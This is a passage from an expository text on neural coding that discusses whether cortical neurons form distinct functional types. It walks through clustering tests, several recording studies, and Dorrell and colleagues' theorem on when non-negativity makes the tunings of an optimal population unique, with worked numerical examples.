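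Suppose a researcher measures the effects of two variables on 36 neurons and represents each neuron's two effects as a vector. If the vectors point in random directions around the circle, the average angle from a neuron to its nearest neighbour is 5 degrees. If the neurons instead form four types of nine, each spread over 10 degrees, the average falls to about 0.6 degrees. A clustering index can be defined as the difference between the random average and the observed average, divided by the random average. This index is 0.88 for the four types and close to 0 for random scatter.

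The result depends on how the random vectors used for comparison are distributed. If neurons that respond more to one variable also tend to respond more to the other, their vectors might be spread evenly over only a quarter of the circle. The average angle would then be about 1.3 degrees and the index 0.74, even if the neurons don't fall into distinct types. Later versions of the test therefore compare the data with random vectors that have the same correlations between variables.

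Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used a related method. They sorted neurons into groups with the k-means algorithm, then measured how well separated the groups were with a silhouette score, which compares a neuron's distance to members of its own group with its distance to the nearest neurons outside. If those distances are 1 and 4, the neuron's score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Because k-means always finds groups, they repeated the procedure on simulated neurons from a single Gaussian cloud with the same size, mean and covariance as the data. Some of the groups found in the mouse visual cortex also appeared in the simulated data, which had no types by construction.

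### Evidence for and against types

Raposo and colleagues recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats, a region that receives many kinds of input and contributes to many behaviours. The rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow, then reported their judgement by moving to one side. The researchers found no evidence that some neurons specialised in the choice and others in the type of stimulus. The effects of these task variables were distributed randomly across neurons. Population activity also occupied different dimensions during deciding and moving, which suggests that the same neurons can serve both purposes without specialising.

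The opposite result came from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a frontal region involved in evaluating options. In Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues' *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right according to which was stronger. Correct choices earned water, with a larger reward on one side. The larger reward switched sides every 80 trials, according to digitalpr.jp's *適切な意思決定を可能にする神経回路* (2019), a press release about the study. The best strategy was to follow the odour when confident and otherwise choose the side with the larger reward.

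Clustering sorted the recorded neurons into nine groups. An earlier version of the work, Hirokawa, Vaughan and Kepecs' *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, matched groups to variables in a model of the rats' choices, including reward size, confidence and integrated value, which combines the two. In the 2019 study, Hirokawa and colleagues also identified neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, and found that these neurons carried a sustained signal of integrated value. This is stronger evidence for a type than clustering alone, because the researchers defined the group by its wiring and then found that its members shared a response.

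Comparing the two studies is difficult because they differ in region, task and method. Posani and colleagues reduced that problem by applying one analysis to recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a single task. The mice turned a wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen. Within a block of trials, the image appeared on one side 80% of the time. For each of 13,733 neurons, the researchers estimated the effects of eight variables, including the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, its movements and the type of block.

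The researchers removed neurons that the model predicted poorly, which left 20 regions with at least the 50 neurons required for the clustering test. Only three regions were significantly more clustered than the simulated data: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that represents the forelimb. The five other primary somatosensory regions tested were not significantly more clustered. Clustering weakened from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a region's clustering and its position in the cortical hierarchy.

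Some types appeared only when the researchers combined regions. Somatomotor regions that had shown no significant clustering individually showed strong clustering when their neurons were pooled, as did the medial regions, but the prefrontal regions did not. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature* in 2026, Lorenzo Posani compared the pattern to voting maps, where whole areas have recognisable preferences but a closer view of any one area shows a mixture.

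The announcement describes most neurons as generalists and specialists as exceptions. The clustering test does not establish this by itself, because neurons can form a distinct type without being specialised. For example, one group in the primary visual cortex responded to a combination of the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice, so its members formed a type with mixed selectivity. The evidence that neurons respond to many variables comes from their tuning vectors.

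### Types limit the number of dimensions

Posani and colleagues also connected neuron types to the dimensionality that Rigotti's group had measured. If every neuron belongs to one of k types and all members of a type respond identically, the population behaves like k neurons, so its responses can occupy at most k dimensions, however many neurons it contains. Real types are less uniform, so the limit is less strict, but more clustering should still go with fewer dimensions.

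The researchers tested this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions carry a substantial share of the variation. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal direction. For example, variances of 5 and 5 give 100/50 = 2 dimensions, while 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. Across 16 combinations of task conditions, the ratio rose along the hierarchy (rank correlation 0.75) and fell as clustering increased (correlation −0.75).

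Even so, in every region, linear readouts could make more than 90% of the possible divisions of the conditions. The clustered regions therefore lost little of the flexibility that mixing is supposed to provide. Participation ratios depend on how evenly activity is spread across dimensions, but a readout can use a dimension with little variance if its signal is reliable.

### Why the results conflict

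An experiment can only separate types along the variables it measures. If one group of neurons follows reward size and another follows confidence, they may look alike in a task where all rewards are equal. In Posani and colleagues' mouse data, one orbital area was among the regions that showed no significant clustering. Hirokawa and colleagues studied rats, and the mice's task did not have large-reward and small-reward sides, so the two results may not conflict. The mouse result shows that orbital neurons need not form types in every task, but it doesn't show whether those mice's neurons would have formed types in the rats' task.

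Sampling may also affect whether neurons appear to fall into types. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports an objection by Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, that researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can miss quiet neurons that respond to a range of stimuli. Denser probes record more of them. Small samples can also hide real clusters. The clustering test has little power in a region with just over 50 usable neurons, so a negative result there is much weaker evidence than one based on hundreds.

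Anne Churchland, who worked on the 2014 rat study and helped to collect the mouse recordings, told The Transmitter that a less structured brain would be easier to build because its axons would not need precise targets. Her argument makes random mixing plausible but doesn't explain why neurons defined by their wiring in the rat orbitofrontal cortex shared a response. Stefano Fusi, another co-author of the mouse study, suggested that neurons might behave differently in emotional, realistic situations.

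In a later study, Salimian, Grier and Kaufman recorded nearly 40,000 neurons from the sensorimotor cortex of mice reaching for and grasping objects. The neurons fell into four groups with characteristic responses, and every recorded area contained all four groups. This differs from the voting-map pattern, in which most of the structure lies between areas. The tasks and descriptions of neural activity also differ, so the two results do not show which pattern is more common.

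### Reading tuning from correlations

A neuron's tuning may also be recoverable from its relations to other neurons, whether or not neurons form distinct types. In *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, Lässig (2026) tested this with recordings of 12,894 neurons from the visual cortex of one mouse. The recordings provided each neuron's average response to the same film clips. Lässig calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons, discarded the film, and trained a transformer to infer preferred orientations from the correlations.

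The transformer was trained on half the neurons, with their preferred orientations given as the correct answers. It was then tested on 512 neurons from the other half, using only the table of correlations among them. Its average error was 25 degrees, compared with 45 for random guessing and 41 for always giving the best single answer. With responses from a "digital twin", a model of the same neurons that removes trial-to-trial noise, the error fell to 20 degrees. In the real recordings, the transformer correctly classified 79% of neurons as preferring orientations closer to horizontal or vertical, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. It also partly predicted where on the screen each neuron responded, accounting for 23% of the variance.

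Surprisingly, correlations reveal the actual orientations that neurons prefer. If the correlation between two neurons depended only on how similar their preferences were, adding 30 degrees to every preference would leave the table of correlations unchanged. The table could then show the order of the preferences but not which neurons preferred vertical. In the primary visual cortex, however, neurons that shared the most common preference were more alike than neurons that shared other preferences. When Lässig gave simulated neurons only this irregularity, the decoder recovered the actual orientations in all 15 runs. Lässig could not remove the irregularity from the real data without leaking the answers, so the explanation rests on the simulation and on ruling out alternatives.

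The decoder largely failed on diagonal preferences, with errors of 36 to 39 degrees for neurons within 15 degrees of a diagonal. In a second dataset of 33 mice, it did no measurably better than a constant guess when all the neurons in a test population came from one animal. Populations that combined several animals gave errors of roughly 35 to 38 degrees, but only with correlations from moving gratings; natural films left almost no orientation signal. For positions on the screen, the decoder could estimate the average location seen by an unfamiliar animal's recorded neurons, but not how the neurons differed within that location.

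Kriegeskorte and Wei's point that geometry does not determine tuning still holds, because Lässig's table has one row per neuron, whereas Q has one row per stimulus, and rotation changes the table but not Q. In the tone-and-flash example, the 45-degree turn changes the correlation between the two units from −0.5 to 0. The decoder therefore receives information about the native axes that Q does not contain. Lässig's results show that some of a neuron's tuning can be inferred from its relations to other real neurons, not that any set of axes would work equally well.

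### Different neurons without distinct types

Orientation tuning also shows how neurons can differ without forming types. Preferred orientations can cover the full range with no gaps. Two neurons that prefer 20 and 70 degrees respond very differently, but there is no natural boundary between them, so any division into classes is the researcher's choice.

Neurons with randomly mixed tuning can be more distinct from one another than neurons that fall into types. Suppose 100 neurons have tuning vectors in random directions in an eight-dimensional space, the number of variables that Posani and colleagues used. A typical neuron's nearest neighbour is about 39 degrees away. A clustering test would find no types, even though no two neurons would be close to interchangeable. This fits the Zuckerman Institute's statement that the mouse neurons rarely duplicate one another. By contrast, three groups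 of 30 identical neurons would pass any reasonable clustering test, although each neuron would have 29 exact duplicates.

Finding distinct types is evidence that the native axes, which correspond to individual neurons, are special. Rotating a population with types usually blurs them, because each new unit blends neurons of several types. If every tuning vector were instead an independent draw from one Gaussian distribution centred on zero, rotating the population would give another set of draws from the same distribution, and the overall pattern of tunings would not show which axes belonged to real neurons.

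Failing to find types is much weaker evidence that the native axes are arbitrary. A tuning vector describes changes in firing, so its entries can be negative even though firing rates can't be. A set of tuning vectors may therefore look the same after rotation even when rotating the neurons' actual responses would produce impossible negative firing rates. Dorrell and colleagues' scattering condition concerns how widely the actual responses spread jointly, which neither a clustering test nor a comparison of pairs of neurons measures.

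## When distinct tunings make the neurons of an optimal population unique

The scattering condition holds when a population's responses spread so widely that every rotation, apart from a reordering of the neurons, would make some activity negative. This matters only if optimal populations are rotations of one another, so Dorrell and colleagues address that first. They show that for a large family of coding problems, one can search for the best Q instead of the best responses. If there is a single best Q, all optimal populations of a given size are rotations of one another.

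### The coding problem

Suppose there are N stimuli. Stimulus i evokes a response vector z<sub>i</sub>, with one entry per unit, and has a target y<sub>i</sub>, which holds the information that later stages need. The simplest version of the problem is to choose the responses and a table of readout weights W that minimise

(average of ‖z<sub>i</sub>‖² over the stimuli) + λ‖W‖²

subject to Wz<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 for every stimulus.

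The first term is the squared activity averaged over stimuli, the second is the sum of squared weights, and λ sets how heavily weights are penalised relative to activity. The equation Wz<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>i</sub> means that a linear readout recovers the target exactly. The responses can be any function of the stimulus, including a nonlinear one. Dorrell and colleagues justify penalising weights by citing evidence that most of the energy a spike uses goes to transmitting it across synapses.

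Suppose there is a single stimulus, its target is the number 4, and λ is 1. If the response vector has squared length q, the smallest weights that recover the target have squared length 16/q, so the total penalty is q + 16/q. This is 10 when q is 2, 8 when q is 4, and 10 again when q is 8. The best q is 4, and every non-negative response vector with that squared length is equally good. With two units, these include (2, 0), (0, 2) and (√2, √2). The optimum therefore determines Q, whose only entry is q, but not the tunings of the individual units.

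### Why the problem is convex in Q

An optimisation problem is convex if any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and its loss is no greater than the same weighted average of their losses. In a convex problem, if no small change can improve a solution, then no other solution is better.

The coding problem is not convex in the responses and weights. Suppose that in one code, unit 1 responds to a tone and unit 2 to a flash, and that a second code swaps the two units along with their readout weights. Both codes work perfectly. If we average them, each unit responds at half strength to both the tone and the flash, and every readout weight is one half. When the tone sounds alone, the averaged readout is half a tone and half a flash.

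The two codes have the same Q, so averaging their Qs leaves it unchanged. Two codes with different Qs can also be combined into one whose Q is the average of theirs, by multiplying every response in both populations by √½, about 0.71, and putting the populations side by side. Each dot product in the combined population is the average of the original two, and no response has become negative. The Qs that non-negative populations can produce therefore form a convex set, which mathematicians call the completely positive matrices. Anirvan Sengupta and colleagues used this fact in 2018 for one objective, and Dorrell and colleagues extend it to many others.

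The costs are also convex in Q. The activity cost is the average of Q's diagonal entries. For the weights that recover the targets and minimise the weight cost, that cost is Tr(YᵀYQ†). Here the columns of Y are the targets, Tr is the sum of diagonal entries, and Q† is the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that ignores directions in which Q is zero. This expression is the matrix counterpart of 16/q in the example and is likewise convex.

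The same treatment covers readouts that add a constant, wide networks with one layer of ReLU units, and a penalty that squares each unit's total absolute activity and adds up the squares. For non-negative responses, this penalty equals the sum of all the entries of Q, which is 8 for the original tone-and-flash code. The ordinary sum of absolute activity is not a function of Q, so the 45-degree turn could raise it from 4 to 4.24.

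The side-by-side construction needs extra units. Dorrell and colleagues therefore assume at least as many units as stimuli, so that Q can have any rank, but with five or more stimuli some non-negative codes need even more units. If there are fewer units than the construction needs, the argument for convexity fails.

### From one best Q to rotations

In a convex problem, a whole range of Qs can share the lowest cost. Theorem 2 assumes that the problem is strictly convex, which means that the cost of a mixture of two different Qs is always lower than the same mixture of their costs. If two Qs tied for the lowest cost, a mixture of them would have a lower cost still, so there can be only one optimal matrix, Q*.

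The penalty on activity helps to determine Q. Without it, a unit with no connection to the output could respond to anything, which would change Q without changing what the network computes. The penalty makes silence optimal for such a unit. Dorrell and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Lukas Braun and colleagues, who found that linear networks computing the same function can have completely unrelated Qs, but that suitable penalties on activity and weights leave only one possible Q.

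Let Z* be the response table of one optimal population. Every other optimal population of the same size has the same Q, so its table is OZ* for some orthogonal matrix O. Every entry of OZ* must also be non-negative. If the only matrices O that satisfy this are those that reorder the neurons, every optimal population of that size contains the same tuning curves.

### The ellipse and the two conditions

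Write μ for the population's mean response vector, with entries μ<sub>1</sub>, μ<sub>2</sub> and so on. Choose a symmetric matrix F whose diagonal entries are μ<sub>1</sub>², μ<sub>2</sub>² and so on. The off-diagonal entries can be anything that leaves F positive definite, meaning that xᵀFx is positive for every non-zero x. Each choice of F defines an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, centred on the mean response:

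E = {μ + x : xᵀF⁻¹x = 1}

The diagonal of F determines how far the ellipse extends along each unit's axis. For unit n, it runs from 0 to 2μ<sub>n</sub>, so it just touches the boundary of the response space where that unit is silent. The off-diagonal entries tilt the ellipse and make it narrower.

Theorem 2 says that only reorderings keep the responses non-negative if at least one F meets two conditions:

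1. The convex hull of the responses contains E. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the response vectors. For points on a page, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.
2. Consider every direction o for which o·z<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 for all stimuli, o·x ≥ 0 for all x in E, and o·x = 0 somewhere on E. The only such directions are the units' own axes.

The first condition requires every unit to be silent for at least one stimulus and to have a strongest response at least twice its mean. Both properties are easy to check in a recording, but a population can have both and still fail the condition.

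The second condition matters when there are three or more units. Suppose three units' responses cover the surface of a ball of radius 1 centred on (1, 1, 1). The ball touches all three walls, and the first condition holds with the ball's surface as E. But rotating the ball about the line from the origin through its centre keeps it in place, so the responses stay non-negative while every tuning curve changes. With only two units, an ellipse that touches both walls cannot be rotated in this way, and the second condition follows from the first.

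The tunings are unique if at least one choice of off-diagonal entries in F gives an ellipse E that fits inside the hull. Suppose two units respond to six stimuli with (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4), (10, 6), (6, 10) and (10, 10) spikes per second. Their means are 5 and 5, so the diagonal entries of F are 25. With zeros off the diagonal, E is a circle of radius 5 around the mean. It touches the horizontal axis at (5, 0), which is outside the hull because the hull meets that axis only between 0 and 4. With off-diagonal entries of 20, E is a long, narrow ellipse that touches the axis at (1, 0) and fits inside the hull, so the two tunings are unique.

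### The proof

Let o be one row of O. The corresponding unit in the rotated population responds to stimulus i with o·z<sub>i</sub>, and this must not be negative.

1. **Non-negativity limits each row.** Every point of E is a weighted average of responses, so o·x ≥ 0 for all x in E. The smallest value of o·x on the ellipse is o·μ − √(oᵀFo), which is its value at the centre minus the half-width of the ellipse in the direction o. Therefore o·μ ≥ √(oᵀFo), and squaring gives (o·μ)² ≥ oᵀFo.
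2. **The limits add up to an equality.** Add these inequalities over all the rows of O. The left-hand sides sum to the squared length of Oμ, which equals the squared length of μ because rotations preserve length. The right-hand sides sum to Tr(OFOᵀ), which equals Tr(F) because rotations preserve this sum too. But the diagonal of F consists of the squared means, so Tr(F) is also the squared length of μ. The two totals are equal, and each inequality must therefore be an equality.
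3. **Equality puts each row on an axis.** For every row, o·x is now exactly zero somewhere on E. The second condition says that such a row must lie along the axis of one original unit. Since the row has length 1 and keeps the responses non-negative, it contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The rows of O are perpendicular, so no two of them pick the same unit, and O is a reordering.

The second step is the main part of the argument, and an example with two units shows how it works. Both units have a mean response of one half and E is circular, so both diagonal entries of F are one quarter. After a rotation through an angle θ, the squared mean responses of the two new units are (1 − sin 2θ)/4 and (1 + sin 2θ)/4, and each must be at least one quarter. A rotation that raises one value lowers the other by the same amount, so both requirements hold only if sin 2θ is zero, which means θ is a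 multiple of 90 degrees. Of these rotations, only the one through zero degrees keeps all the activity non-negative. If reflections are allowed too, the two units can also be swapped.

The same steps work if the new population is larger than the old one. O then has extra rows, and its rows need not have length 1, but the two totals in the second step are still equal. Each new unit must therefore be silent or a scaled copy of one original unit. For example, two units could each carry the tone response at 0.71 of its original strength, which would leave the dot products and the total squared activity unchanged. So the theorem fixes the shapes of the tuning curves, but the number and size of the copies can vary in a larger population.

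The argument for convexity needs at least as many units as stimuli, while the first condition needs more stimuli than units, because an ellipse in d dimensions can only fit inside the hull of at least d + 1 responses. These requirements are compatible because, as Dorrell and colleagues point out, if the best code in an unrestricted population uses only a few units, it is also the best code for any smaller population with room for it. The ellipse test then applies to those few units.

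### Three pairs of units

| Responses | Mean of each unit | Range E must cover | Range of each unit | Does some E fit in the hull? | Unique tunings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2) | 2 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 3 | No | No |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0 to 1.33 | 0 to 1 | No | Yes |

In the first case, the responses are the corners of a square with sides of length 1. A circle of radius 0.5 fits inside the square and touches all four sides, so the theorem applies. Any turn of less than 360 degrees makes some activity negative, as the 45-degree turn did earlier.

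In the second case, both units respond to every stimulus. Rotating the responses clockwise by 18.4 degrees gives (3.16, 0), (1.90, 2.53) and (2.53, 1.26). These are all non-negative, and their dot products are unchanged; that of the first two responses, for example, is still 6. But unit 2 no longer responds to the first stimulus. If the original population was optimal for a cost that depends only on Q, the rotated one is too, and an experimenter who recorded either would have no reason to call its tuning curves the right ones.

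In the third case, the tone-and-flash code, no permitted ellipse fits, because E would have to reach 1.33 on each axis and neither unit ever responds above 1. The tunings are still unique. O maps the response (1, 0) to its first column and (0, 1) to its second, so both columns must be non-negative. They must also be perpendicular, which for non-negative columns means having no non-zero entry in the same row. O therefore has a single 1 in each row and column, so it only reorders the units.

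### What "only when" can mean

Dorrell and colleagues introduce the theorem by saying that O must be a reordering "only when" the tuning curves satisfy one of a family of sufficient scattering conditions, which literally means that the conditions are necessary. The theorem instead proves that the conditions are sufficient, and Dorrell and colleagues go on to say that they "might additionally be necessary". The third case shows that the condition as written is not necessary, because its tunings are unique even though no ellipse fits inside the hull.

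The first and third cases differ only by the response (0, 0). Rotations don't move (0, 0), so adding a stimulus that evokes no activity can't prevent any rotation. But adding it lowers the means enough for the ellipse to fit, so a population that failed the test now passes. Repeating a stimulus can instead make a passing population fail. If the stimulus that evokes (1, 1) in the first case appears ten times instead of once, the means rise to 0.85, the ellipse would have to reach 1.69, and the population fails although its tunings are as unique as before.

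The proof still works if E lies in the cone spanned by the responses, even if it isn't inside their hull. The cone contains every sum of the responses with non-negative weights, whether or not the weights add up to 1. If a row o gives non-negative values for all the responses, it also gives non-negative values for all these sums. E also doesn't have to be centred on the mean response. Its centre can be any vector with positive entries, as long as the diagonal of F contains the squares of those entries, because the second step only uses the fact that rotation preserves this vector's length.

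In an appendix, Dorrell and colleagues prove a simpler theorem, based on earlier work on splitting non-negative tables of data into parts. It requires the cone of responses to contain a particular round cone that touches every wall of the region of non-negative responses. With two units, that round cone fills the quadrant of non-negative responses, and so does the cone spanned by (1, 0) and (0, 1). The simpler theorem therefore covers the tone-and-flash code, which the hull version of Theorem 2 does not cover.

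For two units, the cone condition is necessary and sufficient, so tunings are unique if and only if some stimulus drives only the first unit and another drives only the second. Part of this carries over to larger populations. If unit A fires for every stimulus that makes unit B fire, and the number of stimuli is finite, there is a smallest ratio r of A's response to B's. Rotating those two units by any angle up to arctan r then keeps both of them non-negative. In the second case above, r is one third and arctan r is 18.4 degrees. So when non-negativity is the only thing preventing rotation, tunings can be unique only if they are distinct in the sense that, for every pair of units, each fires for some stimulus that leaves the other silent.

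With three or more units, comparing pairs in this way is not enough. For example, three units might respond to three stimuli with (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each unit fires without each of the others for some stimulus. However, the three responses lie on a round cone that just touches the walls where a unit's activity is zero, so they can rotate about the cone's axis by any angle without any activity becoming negative. A half turn gives (0.33, 0.33, 1.33), (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) and (1.33, 0.33, 0.33), so every unit now responds to every stimulus. Adding three stimuli that each drive one unit alone would block all such rotations. Dorrell and colleagues do not prove that the cone version of their condition is necessary for populations of this size, so that part of their conjecture is still open.

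Constraints other than non-negativity can also fix the tunings. In the second case, suppose that neither unit can exceed 3 spikes per second and that the population can't add units. The clockwise turn would raise the first unit's response to the first stimulus above 3, an anticlockwise turn would do the same to the second unit's response to the second stimulus, and larger turns would make some activity negative. The original tunings are then unique up to swapping the two units, even though they fail every version of the scattering condition.

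An earlier preprint of the paper is less precise on this point than the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the preprint, Dorrell and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that tuning curves "need to be" different enough for the collection to be unique. In the published version, they say that "if" the curves are different enough, no rotation preserves optimality, which matches what the theorem proves. Both versions contain the words "only when" and the conjecture. In the preprint's discussion, they write that function and representation are tightly coupled "often, though not always" at the level of single neurons, but they drop "though not always" in the published version. Their abstract on the conference's page, which describes the result as "partially justifying" single-neuron analysis, is closer to what they proved.

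### Why low correlation is the wrong test

Neuroscientists often measure how different two tuning curves are by their correlation across stimuli. Correlation is a poor guide to uniqueness because it depends on how often each combination of responses occurs, whereas whether a population can be rotated and stay optimal depends on which combinations occur at all.

Suppose two units respond to 100 stimuli. Both are silent for 49, both respond with 1 to another 49, and each responds alone to one of the remaining two. Their correlation is 0.96, and most researchers would call them near-duplicates. But the four kinds of response are still the corners of the square from the first case, and the means are the same, so the theorem applies. It applies only because of the two stimuli that separate the units, and an experimenter who left those out would record two identical tuning curves.

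Now take four stimuli that evoke (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The correlation between the two units' responses is zero, but neither unit is ever silent, and the responses can rotate by up to 26.6 degrees in either direction without becoming negative. The tunings aren't unique even in the second case in the table, where the correlation is −1 and the tuning curves are as different as they can be on that measure.

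Dorrell and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated place cells, neurons that each fire in one part of an environment. The responses satisfy the condition when the two places are well separated, but not when they overlap too much. In the overlapping case, a rotation produces two quite different tuning curves with the same dot products. The rule for two units implies that at least one of the overlapping cells is never active while the other is completely silent.

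Complete silence is a strict requirement, but small departures from it have small effects. If the responses are (1, 0.05), (0.05, 1) and (1, 1), the largest possible turn is arctan 0.05, or 2.9 degrees, so any other optimal pair of tuning curves would look almost the same. The departure is not small for a neuron that fires steadily at a third of its maximum rate whatever the stimulus.

Whether rotation is possible depends on the responses to every condition that the objective covers, including those that an experiment leaves out. Adding stimuli can widen the cone of responses but never narrow it. If a population's responses to a few dozen stimuli already prevent rotation, its responses to everything else it encodes can't make rotation possible again. A recording can therefore establish that the responses are spread widely enough, but if it fails to, responses to the stimuli it left out might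 still prevent rotation.

### Groups that stay apart when their members do not

Dorrell and colleagues also prove a result for populations in which some neurons can rotate among themselves but not with the rest. It applies when the readout can add a constant, so that each neuron's average level carries no information. The problem is then strictly convex in the dot products of the mean-subtracted responses, and these responses are the same in all optimal populations up to a rotation. Each neuron also needs a constant baseline just large enough to keep its activity from going negative, and the squares of these baselines add to the activity penalty.

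Suppose the mean-subtracted responses consist of two groups, x and y, that are range-independent, meaning that the lowest value of any weighted sum of x can occur together with the lowest value of any weighted sum of y. This holds if every x occurs with every y. A unit that mixes the groups needs a baseline of p + q, where p offsets the lowest value of its x part and q offsets the lowest value of its y part. Two separate units carrying the same parts would need baselines of p and q. The mixed unit's squared baseline, (p + q)², exceeds the separate units' total, p² + q², by 2pq. Because the variables average zero, p and q are both positive whenever a unit mixes the groups, so separating the groups always lowers the cost.

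For example, let x and y each be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. If one unit carries x and another carries y, each needs a baseline of 1 to offset its lowest value of −1. The average squared activity is then 4, with 2 from the variation and 2 from the baselines. If the units carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 instead, each needs a baseline of 1.41, because its lowest value is −1.41. The baselines now contribute 4, and the total rises to 6. If x and y were never both −1, the baseline for the sum could be smaller, and the second arrangement might no longer have the higher total.

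Range-independence doesn't limit rotations within a group. Suppose two units respond to the direction θ of a moving object with 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, a third responds to its brightness, and every direction occurs at every brightness. As before, rotating the two waves only shifts their preferred directions. The shifted waves need the same baselines and are equally optimal, so the preferred directions of these two units are arbitrary. But an optimal population can't mix brightness into either of them, so a researcher who found a direction unit that also responded to brightness would have evidence that the population was not optimal for this problem. This is weaker than the uniqueness in Theorem 2, because the baselines don't rotate with the waves and Q therefore differs between the original and shifted populations.

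This result is relevant to the dispute over cell types. The meaningful distinction here is between the direction units and the brightness unit, and a claim that one group encodes direction could be correct even if the exact tuning of its members didn't matter.

### Checking the condition

A plot of the responses is enough to check the condition for two units, but the exact test is hard for large populations. Dorrell and colleagues note that verifying scattering conditions is often NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In 2024, Nicolas Gillis and Robert Luce proposed a way to check one such condition with general-purpose optimisation software, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

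Two quick checks settle some cases. If every unit has a stimulus that drives it alone, the tunings are unique, by the same argument as for the tone and the flash. If some unit never fires without another particular unit, non-negativity alone does not make the tunings unique. The second check takes 999,000 comparisons for 1,000 units, which is trivial for a computer. Populations in which neither condition holds, like the three units that could turn about their central line, need the full test. Most real populations would probably need it, because few neurons in a large recording are likely to have a stimulus that drives them alone.

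Finding the optimum is also hard, despite the convexity in Q, because deciding whether a given Q could come from a non-negative population is NP-hard. In the preprint, Dorrell and colleagues call efficient optimisation a major expected benefit of convexity, but because of this NP-hardness they are more cautious in the published version. They suggest optimising the responses directly and then using the scattering conditions to try to prove that the result is the best possible.

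Those conditions alone can't show that a population is optimal, because they don't take the costs into account. Doubling every response in a population doubles its means and leaves its cone unchanged, so the original and doubled populations either both pass the test or both fail. But they have different Qs, and at most one can be optimal. If a neuroscientist finds that recorded neurons are spread widely enough, they have learned that no rotation of those neurons would be a possible set of firing rates. To conclude that any optimal brain would contain the same neurons, they must also show that the recorded Q is the best one for the population's task and costs.

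## When an optimal neuron carries a single variable

A neuron's tuning can be unique even when the neuron carries more than one variable. Suppose an animal sees two cues, each present or absent, and four units each respond to one of the four combinations. Each combination drives only one unit, so if this population is optimal, its tunings are unique, even though each unit's response depends on both cues. Conversely, the cosine and sine units described earlier carry only direction, but their tunings are not unique because their preferred directions are arbitrary.

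The theorem on unique tunings therefore can't explain why some neurons respond to a single variable that people can name. Related results address this by comparing the efficiency of modular and mixed-selective codes.

### The cost of mixing

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues considered neurons whose activity is a weighted sum of several variables plus a constant baseline. They assumed that the variables are statistically independent and that each ranges equally far above and below its mean. They proved that, among non-negative codes with the same total variance, the ones with the lowest squared activity are those in which no neuron carries more than one variable.

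If two independent variables, x and y, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, each has a variance of 1/3. In a modular code, one neuron responds with 1 + x and the other with 1 + y. A neuron's average squared activity is its variance plus its squared mean, so the total for the two neurons is 2.67, with 0.67 from variation and 2 from the baselines. Rotating the code by 45 degrees, so that the neurons carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, raises each baseline to 1.41, just as it did when x and y could only be −1 or 1. The total rises by 75%, to 4.67.

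Even slight mixing raises the loss considerably. Turning the modular code by an angle φ of up to 90 degrees adds 2 sin 2φ to the loss, so a turn of 5 degrees raises it by 13%.

### Which extremes occur together

Independence matters in this proof only because it guarantees that x and y sometimes take their lowest values together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaces independence with a condition on the variables' joint range, the set of combinations that occur at all. If the range is rectangular, so that every extreme of one variable occurs with every extreme of the other, the optimal code is modular even when the variables are correlated. For example, x and y might each be −1 or 1 and agree 90% of the time. The modular code is still optimal because the two combinations in which they disagree also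 occur.

Cutting off the corners of the range can reverse the result. Suppose x and y are again spread evenly, but only over the diamond where their absolute values add up to at most 1.

| Joint range | Code | Variation | Baselines | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Modular | 0.67 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Square | Turned by 45 degrees | 0.67 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Diamond | Modular | 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 |
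| Diamond | Turned by 45 degrees | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

In the diamond, x and y are uncorrelated, but they never approach their lowest values together, so a neuron that carries their sum needs a baseline of only 0.71. The turned code is optimal here and its tunings are unique. An experimenter who varied x and y would call both neurons mixed-selective, but one who used x + y and x − y would call them modular, because the diamond is a square along those axes. Whether a neuron "carries one variable" therefore depends on the choice of variables, and in the theory the optimal code tends to separate variables whose joint range is roughly rectangular.

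The data don't have to fill the corners completely. For uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1, the exact condition is that the convex hull of the data contains a circle of radius 1. The four corners of the square can therefore be cut off equally until the shape is almost a regular octagon. When the variables are correlated, an ellipse replaces the circle. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues built a dataset close to this limit and found that removing a single data point changed the optimal code from modular to mixed.

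This sensitivity comes partly from the assumption that the network must reproduce every data point perfectly, however rare. When the researchers allowed small errors, very unlikely combinations no longer affected the optimal code.

### When the inputs already overlap

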